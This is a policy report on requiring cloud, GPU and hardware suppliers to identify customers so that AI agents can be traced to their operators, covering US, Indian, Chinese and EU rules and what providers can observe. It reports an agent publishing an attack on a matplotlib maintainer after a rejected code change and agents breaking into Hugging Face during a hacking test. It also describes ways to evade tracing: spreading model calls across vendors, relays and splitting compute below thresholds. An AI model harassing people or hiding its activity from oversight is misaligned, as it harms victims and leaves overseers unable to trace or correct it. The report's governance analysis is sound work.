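# Cloud hosting, GPU rental and consumer hardware as enforcement points for AI agent identity

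## What an agent runs on and what an identity duty asks for

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with little supervision. People use agents to write code, shop, answer customers and send messages, and some use them for fraud or harassment. The law does not treat an agent as a person, so when an agent does harm, somebody has to find the human or company behind it. Every agent runs on some machine, so one group of proposals would require whoever supplies the machine to establish who the customer is, much as a bank does. The US Commerce Department proposed such a requirement for cloud companies in 2024. A requirement of this kind, whether a law or a contract imposes it, is an identity duty.

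How much the identity duty achieves depends on which parts of an agent the supplier provides. Those parts can be in different buildings and run by different companies.

### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the file on servers they control, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and for a large model it takes specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs).

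A model on its own takes in text and gives out text. The program around it, the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends them to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model gives a final answer. The agent acts on the outside world through the harness, except for a few tools, such as web search, that the model's host may run itself.

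To do that, the harness needs a network connection, which gives it an internet address, and accounts, such as an email address, a login at a code-hosting site and perhaps a payment card. Outsiders can see the account that posts and the address that connects, but not the weights or the chips.

No single supplier has to provide all of this. Codex runs on the user's own computer and normally sends its model calls to OpenAI, but the user can change the destination. NVIDIA's documentation page *Agent harnesses* gives a few lines of configuration that point Codex at an open-weight model on the same machine, so the model calls no longer reach OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, sells a hosted service, described in its *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, in which the company runs the harness and logs every model call, tool call and result. Even in that service, the harness is separate from the sandbox,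 the enclosed environment where the agent's code runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's engineers separated the two partly because customers wanted agents to work inside their own private clouds.

### Five routes to the computing

For an identity duty, the most useful way to sort agents is by where inference happens. In the table below, an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

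| Route | Who supplies the computing | What that supplier normally knows | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model over an API | The model's developer, or a cloud company that resells access | The account, the payment details, the text and time of each model call | The harness, the tools, what the agent does with the output |
| Open-weight model at an inference host | A company that runs models on its own or rented chips and sells access by the request | Much the same: account, payment, text and time of calls | Much the same |
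| Rented server or GPU | A cloud provider, or a separate chip owner who rents through a marketplace | The account, the payment details, which machine the customer had and when | Which programs run on it, and whether any of them is an agent |
| Peer-to-peer inference network | Many independent machines with no single operator | Fragments: each owner's share of the computation and the addresses that connect to it | Who is behind a request, and usually the agent's history as a whole |
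| Own machine | Nobody, once the shop has sold the hardware | At most, who bought the device | Everything the agent does |

An agent can fall under more than one row. If someone runs the harness on a rented server and buys model calls from a closed-model vendor, each company holds part of the record.

The API and inference-host rows look alike because *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of company as a single type of vendor, which logs the input, output, time, session and account of each call and observes nothing beyond its own API. The logging is an assumption, and practice varies. For example, OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention. According to Bolin, it then keeps a decryption key for the customer but none of the customer's data.

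### The customer, the label and the link

Writers on agent identity often run together the customer record, the agent's label and the connection between them.

Customer identification, which banks call know-your-customer (KYC), means checking and recording who a paying customer is. The record covers the person or company but not any agents they run, so a verified customer may have forty agents on one server or none.

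An agent identifier is a label or credential that an agent presents to others and that someone can trace to a responsible party. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses versions ranging from a notice that an agent is involved to a unique ID for each running copy. The ID might be sent as a header on the agent's requests, and it could point to an "agent card" that lists the user, the developers and the compute provider. Anyone can make up a name, so an identifier's usefulness depends on the information behind it.

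Binding links a customer record to a particular agent's actions. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, split it into authenticating an identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates and vehicle registries, which connect a car to a driver. A supplier that checks passports has authenticated its customers' identities but has not linked them to any agent or action.

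Two designs show how much work it takes to fully bind an agent to its operator. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) concerns a national agent-identity layer in China, where a person proves identity once. The operator must then separately register each agent's public key and accept a credential that ties the key to that identity. Sub-agents that share the parent's tool server inherit the link. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that logging in with a key guarantees neither who the operator is nor which code the agent is running. It therefore asks for more, proposing biometric checks on the operator and cryptographic proofs about the program.

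The large number of agents makes the link to a human more necessary. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, compares tying an AI's actions to a human with KYC in banking, but points out that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity. One customer record can therefore cover many agents that start and stop within minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a standard of knowing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. A customer record helps show only on whose behalf an agent acted, and only to someone who already knows which supplier to ask.

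### Tracing one message back to a person

Suppose an agent writes and sends a shop owner an email threatening to publish false accusations unless the shop pays. An investigation would run roughly as follows.

1. The shop owner has the message and the sender's address, which lead to a webmail account.
2. The webmail company has the sign-up details, which may be false, and the internet addresses from which the account's user logged in. Police can obtain both through legal process.
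3. An internet address leads to whoever supplied the harness's connection. That may be a cloud provider, a home internet company or a relay service that hides the true origin. Chan and colleagues caution that addresses change and that several users may share one.
4. If the address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider looks up which customer had that machine at that hour. An identity duty on the provider takes effect here. With it, police get a verified name; without it, they may get a throwaway email address and a prepaid card.
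5. Police must still show that the customer's agent sent the threat, and not an intruder on the server or a colleague with the password. The model calls would be good evidence. Nothing in the email tells anyone which company, if any, handled them.

When an agent uses a closed model over an API, the vendor may well hold the account and the text of the threat, but investigators do not know which vendor to approach. They have the same problem with an open-weight model at an inference host, and there are more companies to ask because any host may serve the same model. If the harness and an open-weight model both run on a rented server, the address leads directly to the supplier and then to a customer, but the supplier normally has no transcript of the model's output, so step 5 fails. In a peer-to-peer network, no company holds the model calls or a customer list, so investigators can follow only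 the harness's own connection. If the agent runs on the operator's own machine, the investigation depends on the home internet company's subscriber record, and a relay service or a café's wireless network is enough to defeat it.

Chocron and colleagues attribute the problem to evidence being split between the victim, who sees the agent's acts, and the vendor, who sees the model calls. Neither can link the two alone. Investigators can still trace an agent by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. That is enough for a single incident, but many incidents are hard to handle this way because each needs its own investigation across several organisations. They propose that an authorised body plant recognisable content where the agent will read it, and that the vendor then search its logs for that content. This works only where there is a vendor.

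In February 2026, an agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used public account data to reconstruct 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't identify the operator. The operator eventually came forward, anonymously. The Shamblog reported that the operator had run the harness on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see all of the agent's activity. Shambaugh had only public evidence, and records held by GitHub or the model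 providers might have helped identify the operator. Even a name would not have shown whether the operator directed the attack. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that there was no agent at all.

The victim in July, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was far better equipped. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the agents' break-in, but wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had driven the attack, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its own models during an internal test of the models' hacking ability, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Customer identification would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew who was running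 the test and the missing information was the link between the traffic and that test.

### What compute providers could be asked to do

In 2024 Chan and colleagues arranged deployments on a spectrum from centralised to decentralised and considered who could supply information about agents along it. At the centralised end, a deployer such as OpenAI operates a model or a whole agent and serves it to users. The deployer can access the inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers, monitor in real time and keep logs. The compute provider, which supplies and maintains the hardware, has no separate enforcement role at this end. It may be the same company as the deployer. If not, it is one of the parties an agent card might list.

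Further along, users download a model and run it on cloud machines without a deployer. The compute provider's main task here is to notice large deployments, work out whether they are running agents, and ask the customer for proof of measures such as identifiers or logs. Chan and colleagues focus on large deployments because these could give one user vast numbers of agents and use enough resources to be noticeable. At the decentralised end, people use their own hardware and there is no compute provider to ask, so Chan and colleagues turn to the services agents need. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent without an identifier from a trusted deployer.

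Workload size is a poor trigger for checks meant to catch the kind of harm in the examples above. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was one harness on one virtual machine, with its model calls spread over several vendors, so none of those suppliers would necessarily have noticed a large workload. The 2024 paper notes that a user might assemble an agent from different deployers' systems, each too minor to justify measures by itself, but the task it gives compute providers would not catch such an agent. It also leaves open whether a provider can tell agents from other heavy workloads.

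The paper expected deployers to cover a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were then available only through them. Chocron and colleagues argue that deployers are still the more convenient route, though Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own infrastructure for forensic work in July 2026. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog summary of the 2024 paper, Chan concedes that people who run their own agents bear the burden of providing identifiers and logs, which does not address deliberate misuse. Chan and colleagues warn against shifting that burden to cloud companies because a handful of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

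In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues move from monitoring agents to binding them to someone who can be held accountable. To keep that person's name private, they suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when an injured party or a court has grounds, as internet companies already do in criminal investigations. They acknowledge that weaker anonymity exposes people to harassment and discourages whistleblowers, and they conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

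They also explain why existing logins are a weak substitute. The access token that lets an agent into one service cannot be used to link its activity there to its activity elsewhere, or to link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. They expect little from auditing cloud companies if many users modify and deploy agents themselves, and they write that no intermediary can monitor agents on local machines. They suggest collecting incident reports from whoever dealt with the agent, but admit that the victim of an anonymous agent may have no information that an investigator could follow up.

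## Customer identification rules for cloud providers

A company that rents out servers often knows little about its customers. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what cloud providers collected before opening an account, commenters described no common practice beyond collecting an email address and a payment method. Customer identification rules would also require providers to verify a customer's name. Such a rule has to set a minimum customer size for these checks. That minimum matters a great deal for agents because they need so little computing.

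### The programme the United States proposed in 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a proposed rule that sets out a full customer identification programme for cloud providers. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also runs US export controls, to carry out two executive orders. Order 13984, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Order 14110, from October 2023, added a concern that foreign customers might train large AI models on rented chips and use those models in attacks.

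The proposal applied to infrastructure as a service, which means renting out processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice. When Commerce asked how broad the scope should be, some commenters wanted it as broad as possible to catch more malicious activity, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software or development platforms over the internet. Commerce limited the proposal to infrastructure, but defined it broadly enough to include free trials and proxy services. A company that only sells calls to a model does not obviously fit the definition, since its customers cannot install their own programs.

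If a two-person firm in Lisbon wanted to rent a small virtual server from an American provider to run an agent's harness, the provider would first have to determine whether the firm was a foreign customer. It would then collect the firm's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. It would also record the IP addresses from which the firm logged in to manage its account, with the date and time of each login.

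The firm might be a front for somebody else, so the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners. The proposal defined these as the individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would then verify this information, either with documents, such as a passport or company registration, or by other methods, such as comparing the firm's details with a public database.

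The provider would need a written procedure for customers it could not verify. The procedure would have to cover when to refuse an account, what the customer could do on the server while checks continued, and when to close an existing account or watch it more closely. The provider would have to keep its records for at least two years after the account was last used or closed, and certify its programme to Commerce every year.

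Many customers never deal directly with the provider. A foreign reseller opens an account and rents the capacity to others, sometimes without recording who they are. A court order served on the American provider then produces only the reseller's name. Commerce proposed requiring American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran identification programmes, and to cut off those that did not.

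After an investigation, Commerce could also have prohibited or restricted accounts for people in a country where many foreigners used American infrastructure for attacks or resold it to attackers. It could have done the same to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. A provider could have avoided the identification duty by showing Commerce that it followed good security practices for deterring abuse.

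The AI part of the proposal was a separate reporting duty. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have had to report the customer and the training run. Order 14110 set a provisional threshold for such models at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold. Agents use already-trained models, so running an agent would not have triggered a report.

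The identification duty, by contrast, had no minimum size, so the Lisbon firm would have had to prove its identity even to rent one cheap server. Police who traced an agent to that server could have obtained the firm's verified name and the identity of its owners. The provider's identification records would not have shown what software the server was running.

An American who rented the same server would have faced no such verification, because both executive orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers against foreign threats. If an American's agent blackmailed an American shop from an American server, the provider might still have only the customer's email address and card number. A foreigner who could pass for an American at sign-up would also have avoided the rest of the programme.

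The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110, the basis for the training reports and the resellers' checks, in January 2025. The revocation did not affect Order 13984, a separate basis for identifying customers that Trump had signed at the end of his first term. The export rule that Commerce issued in November 2026 did not finalise the proposal. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, whereas the 2024 programme was to go into a different part of Commerce's rules.

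### A scheme for the largest customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had much narrower aims in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023. They wanted the US government to know who was developing the most capable models, and they wanted to close a loophole in export controls that let companies rent advanced chips they could not buy. Under their scheme, providers would identify customers whose use of computing passed a threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government.

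The threshold was to change over time so that it continued to cover frontier development without affecting other customers. The case for this is strong for training, because a frontier training run takes so many chips that few customers qualify and a provider can look at each one carefully. Renting also allows finer control than selling. A government has little control over a chip once it leaves the country, while a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend access at any time.

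Neither advantage applies to agents. An operator who rents one server is far below any threshold that would single out frontier developers. Lowering the threshold to include that operator would also include almost every other cloud customer, so the scheme would lose the selectiveness that kept its costs low.

Egan and Heim also thought the scheme needed matching rules abroad to work in the long run. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised this concern only about the 2024 proposal's AI-model provisions. They asked Commerce to hold those provisions back until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary ones, but supported customer identification as an important step despite its limitations.

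### The export rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect in November 2026 also concentrates on large users. It comes from export-control law, which had long treated renting a chip differently from selling one. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, traces this distinction to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau confirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that needed a licence to receive a restricted chip could therefore use the same chip remotely in a third country.

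The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that freedom. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while the bureau continued to collect comments. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as preventing customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the term that US regulations now use for AI, under a recent executive order.)

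The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if they are going to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Dubai. The bureau decides applications case by case.

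This only partly reverses the 2009 position. The licence covers the chips, and renting out computing is still not an export in itself. A data centre with no Chinese customers, or whose Chinese customers use little computing, can operate as before. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Ohio does not seem to need a licence, because nobody has exported it and the rule's summary refers to overseas data centres. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have applied to American providers directly.

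A licence is necessary only if the party shipping or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use them. In the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. An exporter therefore gains nothing by not asking who the data centre's customers are. The rule also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip foundries to carry out robust due diligence on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

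This duty concerns corporate identity. A data centre has to find out who owns its customer and where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but not which employee set up a particular agent. It is hard to see how the test would apply to an individual renting a single machine, because individuals have no headquarters.

An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, put a similar duty on buyers. As one condition of certain chip exports to China, it required the recipient to use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. These checks, too, were meant to keep prohibited users out and did not cover a permitted user's agents.

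#### Later changes and existing customers

The November rule covers data centres whose customers change after the chips arrive. If an operator in Frankfurt bought chips to serve German manufacturers and signed a large contract with a Chinese company two years later, it would need a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export, and that chips remain covered when they are built into a foreign-made server.

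Data centres that were already supplying a significant volume to such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The deadline is awkward for operators who had relied on guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May 2026 about chips for companies based in the same countries. The bureau assured bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they had. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements as significant but contestable.

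The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau exempts them because it does not think they pose the same security threat. However, somebody has to know what the customer is running to apply the exception, and company registers and passports do not contain that information.

#### What 12 million means

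A "significant" volume is anything above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's power, is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to just under 760 H100s.

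| Equipment supplied to a covered customer | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server running a harness, with no AI chips | None that counts | 0% |
| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.13% |
| One server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 1.05% |
| 760 H100s | 12,008,000 | Just over 100% |

The number is smaller for newer chips such as Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. About 330 B200s reach the threshold, which is still hundreds of times what one agent needs. A harness that calls a model hosted elsewhere needs no AI chip of its own, and an open-weight model that fits on one H100 can do the rest of the work.

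The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by splitting the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If two sites each supply 400 H100s to a Chinese company, each site's total is 6,320,000. The rule applies if the sites are linked, because their combined total is 12,640,000, but not if they are separate.

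Customers could also get round this control by splitting their orders between unrelated providers. A company could rent 700 H100s, with a combined total processing performance of 11,060,000, from one provider and the same number from another. If each chip served ten agents at a time, each contract would support 7,000 agents, and the provider could supply it without a licence under this control. Splitting the chips this way would hinder the training of a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but agents can run in different places.

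It is not entirely clear whether the total is counted for each customer or across all covered customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each corporate customer. But the law firm Morrison Foerster refers to access by companies in the plural, and advises operators to consider keeping covered customers' computing separate from everyone else's. If all covered customers are counted together, the rule would indirectly reach fairly small ones. A data centre would exceed the threshold if it served 760 small Chinese companies with one H100 each, and the operator would have to know where each company was headquartered. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be important subjects for comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

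### Rules without a minimum size

India had already chosen to cover everyone. In April 2022 its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an order covering data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual private servers, and virtual private network (VPN) companies, which hide a customer's internet address behind one of their own. They had to record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, along with the customer's ownership, the purpose and dates of the hire, the email and internet address used at sign-up, and the internet addresses assigned afterwards. They had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left.

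The assigned addresses and dates are the most useful items for tracing an agent, because they let the provider look up who was renting an address at a given time. The login addresses listed in Order 13984 help later, when police know the account and want to find the person using it. Neither list is enough when hundreds of VPN customers share one address at once. In that case, the company would also need a log of individual connections.

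Rather than comply, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India around June 2022, and Proton VPN did the same in September. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain. CERT-In postponed the customer checks to 25 September 2022 and said that the VPN duties did not cover companies' internal networks. SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the order in the Delhi High Court with legal help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group.

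These departures are limited evidence of how cloud providers would respond to such rules. A VPN company sells privacy, and one that has promised to keep no logs cannot obey such an order without breaking that promise. An ordinary cloud provider already takes payment details and loses much less by asking for a name. Amazon and Microsoft kept their data centres in India. After the departures, though, someone who wanted to hide an agent could easily run the harness on a server at home and send its traffic through a VPN company that no longer had any machines in India.

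China has had a broad real-name rule for longer. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as internet access, domain registration and messaging, and to refuse users who don't provide them. Alibaba Cloud makes customers complete real-name registration before they can buy servers in mainland China. This check covers even customers who rent a single machine, which is the scale at which people run agents. But the registration identifies the account holder, and the Chinese design for a national agent-identity layer still needs a separate step to register each agent's key.

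The European Union's nearest equivalents do not require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires domain-name registries and registrars to verify who registers a name, but its rules for cloud providers cover security and incident reporting. Since August 2026 the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to order a service provider in another to hand over subscriber data. This speeds up investigations, but a provider can hand over only the data it has, which may include a name it never checked.

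### Privacy, cost and the other objections

The privacy objection is that a rule without a minimum size makes every customer it covers hand over personal details, even though nearly all cloud customers are innocent. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposal would harm users around the world who value the privacy and security of sensitive personal and commercial information. Earlier commenters had asked Commerce to make the programme compatible with European and Californian privacy law.

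Commerce replied that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with national and international obligations. In its view, either the law did not protect the information or the collection fell under an exemption. Order 13984 also called for limits on third parties' access to the records. Commerce's reply addresses whether the collection is legal, but it does not help a dissident who hosts a website on an American server and fears being identified at home. An intermediary like the one Chan and colleagues suggest for agents could keep the dissident's name from the cloud provider, but the dissident would still have to trust the intermediary.

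Collecting identity documents also creates a risk that they will be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach at an outside customer-service contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, submitted in disputes over their age. A cloud provider could reduce this risk by checking a document, recording the result and deleting the image. It would still need to keep the customer's name for the record to be useful to the police. Keeping records longer makes old cases easier to solve but leaves more data exposed, which makes India's five-year period harder to defend than the two years in the American proposal.

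Most commenters on the 2021 notice expected compliance to be a substantial burden on providers, and many asked for a risk-based approach, in which providers check some customers more closely than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that at least some providers would face compliance costs, but said that its standards took account of a provider's size, complexity and risks, and that providers could apply for exemptions. Some commenters opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the executive order.

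Flexible standards help, but a small provider still has to write a programme, train staff to run it and certify it every year, with fewer customers to spread the cost across. Applying for an exemption also takes a written submission. If a provider uses a risk-based approach to save money by checking its smallest and cheapest accounts least, it will be least careful about the accounts that an agent's operator is likely to open.

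Critics also doubted that the checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, agreed with the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but argued that the proposed solutions would be ineffective. Some of the 2021 commenters had already argued that malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. Such actors can buy a stolen identity, pay somebody else to open the account, or break into an honest customer's server.

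The objection is convincing for professional criminals but less so for people who run agents carelessly. Someone who does not expect an agent to do harm, as may have been true of the operator in the Shambaugh case, has little reason to buy a stolen passport before renting a server. If agents often cause trouble their operators did not intend, a verified customer record may be more useful for agents than it was for the hackers Commerce had in mind.

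Finally, commenters warned in 2021 that foreign customers might move to providers based abroad if Commerce restricted their accounts. Commerce said that it had studied the Treasury's sanctions procedures and tried to keep costs to American companies low. It could not prevent customers from moving, which is why Egan and Heim wanted international alignment. The problem is worse for agents than for the training runs that concerned them. Few places have thousands of advanced chips to rent, so a handful of governments could cover most of them. But a harness runs on an ordinary server, which a customer who dislikes one country's checks can rent almost anywhere.

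## What a cloud provider can tell about an agent on its servers

Suppose the two-person firm in Lisbon has passed every identity check and rents three small servers. One hosts the firm's website, one sends invoices overnight, and one runs an agent's harness. The provider knows who the customer is, but to bind that identity to the agent, it would also have to know which server the agent is on and what the agent has done. It can't determine either from the data that cloud providers normally keep.

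### What providers record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud providers could help enforce AI regulation. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. It focuses mainly on the training of the most advanced models, but its categories of data apply to any rented machine. The last column of the table applies them to the Lisbon firm's agent.

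| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it shows about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, login addresses | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Who rents the server |
| Billing data | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | A small server ran all month |
| Data on groups of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Nothing unusual |
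| Data on single machines | How hard an AI chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Nothing, because the server has no AI chip |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings | No, by design | Which program is the agent, and much of what it did |

Only the information in the last row answers the question, and Heim and colleagues found that providers do not typically keep or inspect it. Providers could inspect it on an ordinary rented server because they control the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. An engineer with that control could copy a customer's memory. But companies put payrolls, medical records and trade secrets on rented servers because they trust the provider not to look.

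The same restraint limits what a provider can do after a complaint. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, but say providers cannot currently cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If police trace a threat to the Lisbon firm's third server, the provider can shut that server down. If the firm had put its website and agent on one server, the website would go down too.

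A provider can see more when the customer also buys a service that handles the agent's model calls. IDM's *Every AI Request Gets a Name Attached* describes one from Cloudflare, a web security company that also rents out computing. A business sends its model calls through Cloudflare's gateway, which adds a verified user ID to the record of each call so that administrators can see which person or system made it. This comes close to binding, but an agent that calls its model directly leaves no record at the gateway.

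Sometimes the provider lacks even a customer record. Chatterjee (2026) announced in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that any agent could use a temporary account to put a live program on Cloudflare's servers within seconds. Cloudflare offered these accounts because the usual process, designed for humans, stopped agents that needed to deploy something. The American proposal of 2024 covered free trials, so a similar rule would probably have required Cloudflare to find out who was behind such an account, or at least whether that person was foreign.

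### Why training stands out and an agent does not

A provider can recognise a frontier training run without looking at the code. The run keeps tens of thousands of AI chips busy at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to the internet. Often the order alone is enough to identify it, because hardly anyone else rents so many chips on such a fast network. Heim and colleagues therefore propose to filter by size first and ignore the vast majority of customers' workloads.

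The Lisbon agent belongs to that majority. Its harness uses little computing power because it spends much of its time waiting for replies. It sends many short web requests, but so do programs that compare hotel prices. The provider can see which addresses the server contacts, and regular connections to a model vendor are a clue. But a shop's customer-service chatbot makes the same connections, and an operator could hide them with a relay.

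If the firm rents a GPU and runs an open-weight model on it, the provider can measure how heavily the chip is used. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably recognise large-scale inference this way, but one chip is not large-scale. A model also does the same kind of calculation for an agent as for a translation service, and the two differ in the harness, the software around the model.

Researchers have measured how well software can classify this kind of work, but under easier conditions than in a commercial cloud. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study whose classifiers told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy, using data collected at MIT from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. In such studies, researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent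 customer to a regulator.

The errors would be worse for agents because they are mixed in with so many other programs. Suppose a provider has a million servers, 10,000 of them run agents, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of each group. It would flag 9,500 servers with agents and 49,500 without, so about five in six flagged servers would not be running agents. The real accuracy would probably be below 95%, because an agent's harness looks much more like other web programs than one model design looks like another.

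### What encryption hides

A harness normally encrypts its connections to websites and model vendors, so the provider can see where the data goes, when, and how much there is, but cannot read it.

The size and timing of encrypted data packets can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. In the 2025 study *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers recorded encrypted conversations with 28 models, which send their replies a few words at a time. They trained classifiers to use packet size and timing to pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. Even with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic, the classifiers for many of the models raised no false alarms, though they found only 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic.

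A cloud provider is well placed to collect such data. But the study tested whether an observer could recognise a topic, not whether the observer could tell if a person or an agent was asking. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have also since added random padding to disguise the size of their replies.

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a customer's memory while the program is running, so even an engineer who controls the hypervisor cannot read it. The provider still has the billing data and can see the volume and destination of traffic, but it cannot inspect the harness, even under a court order. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, customers could also use the technique to prove facts about their programs without revealing the code. The proof would rely on attestation, a signed statement from the chip. The Lisbon firm could then prove which harness it was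 running, if it wanted to.

### Splitting the work

A customer who knows that providers look for large jobs can divide a job into small ones. Researchers call this compute structuring, after breaking up a bank deposit to stay below the reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways to do this with a training run. A developer can train a model in stages, each in a different account or with a different provider, and move the partly trained weights from one to the next. The developer can also run parts of the training in several places at the same time and regularly combine the results, or disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

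Seferis and Fist's detection method starts by sorting individual jobs. The provider works out each job's total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines, and compares each figure with a threshold. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations as the first threshold. This is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the US order required reports, so that the pieces of a divided training run still exceed it.

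The second step adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. An inspection follows if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed.

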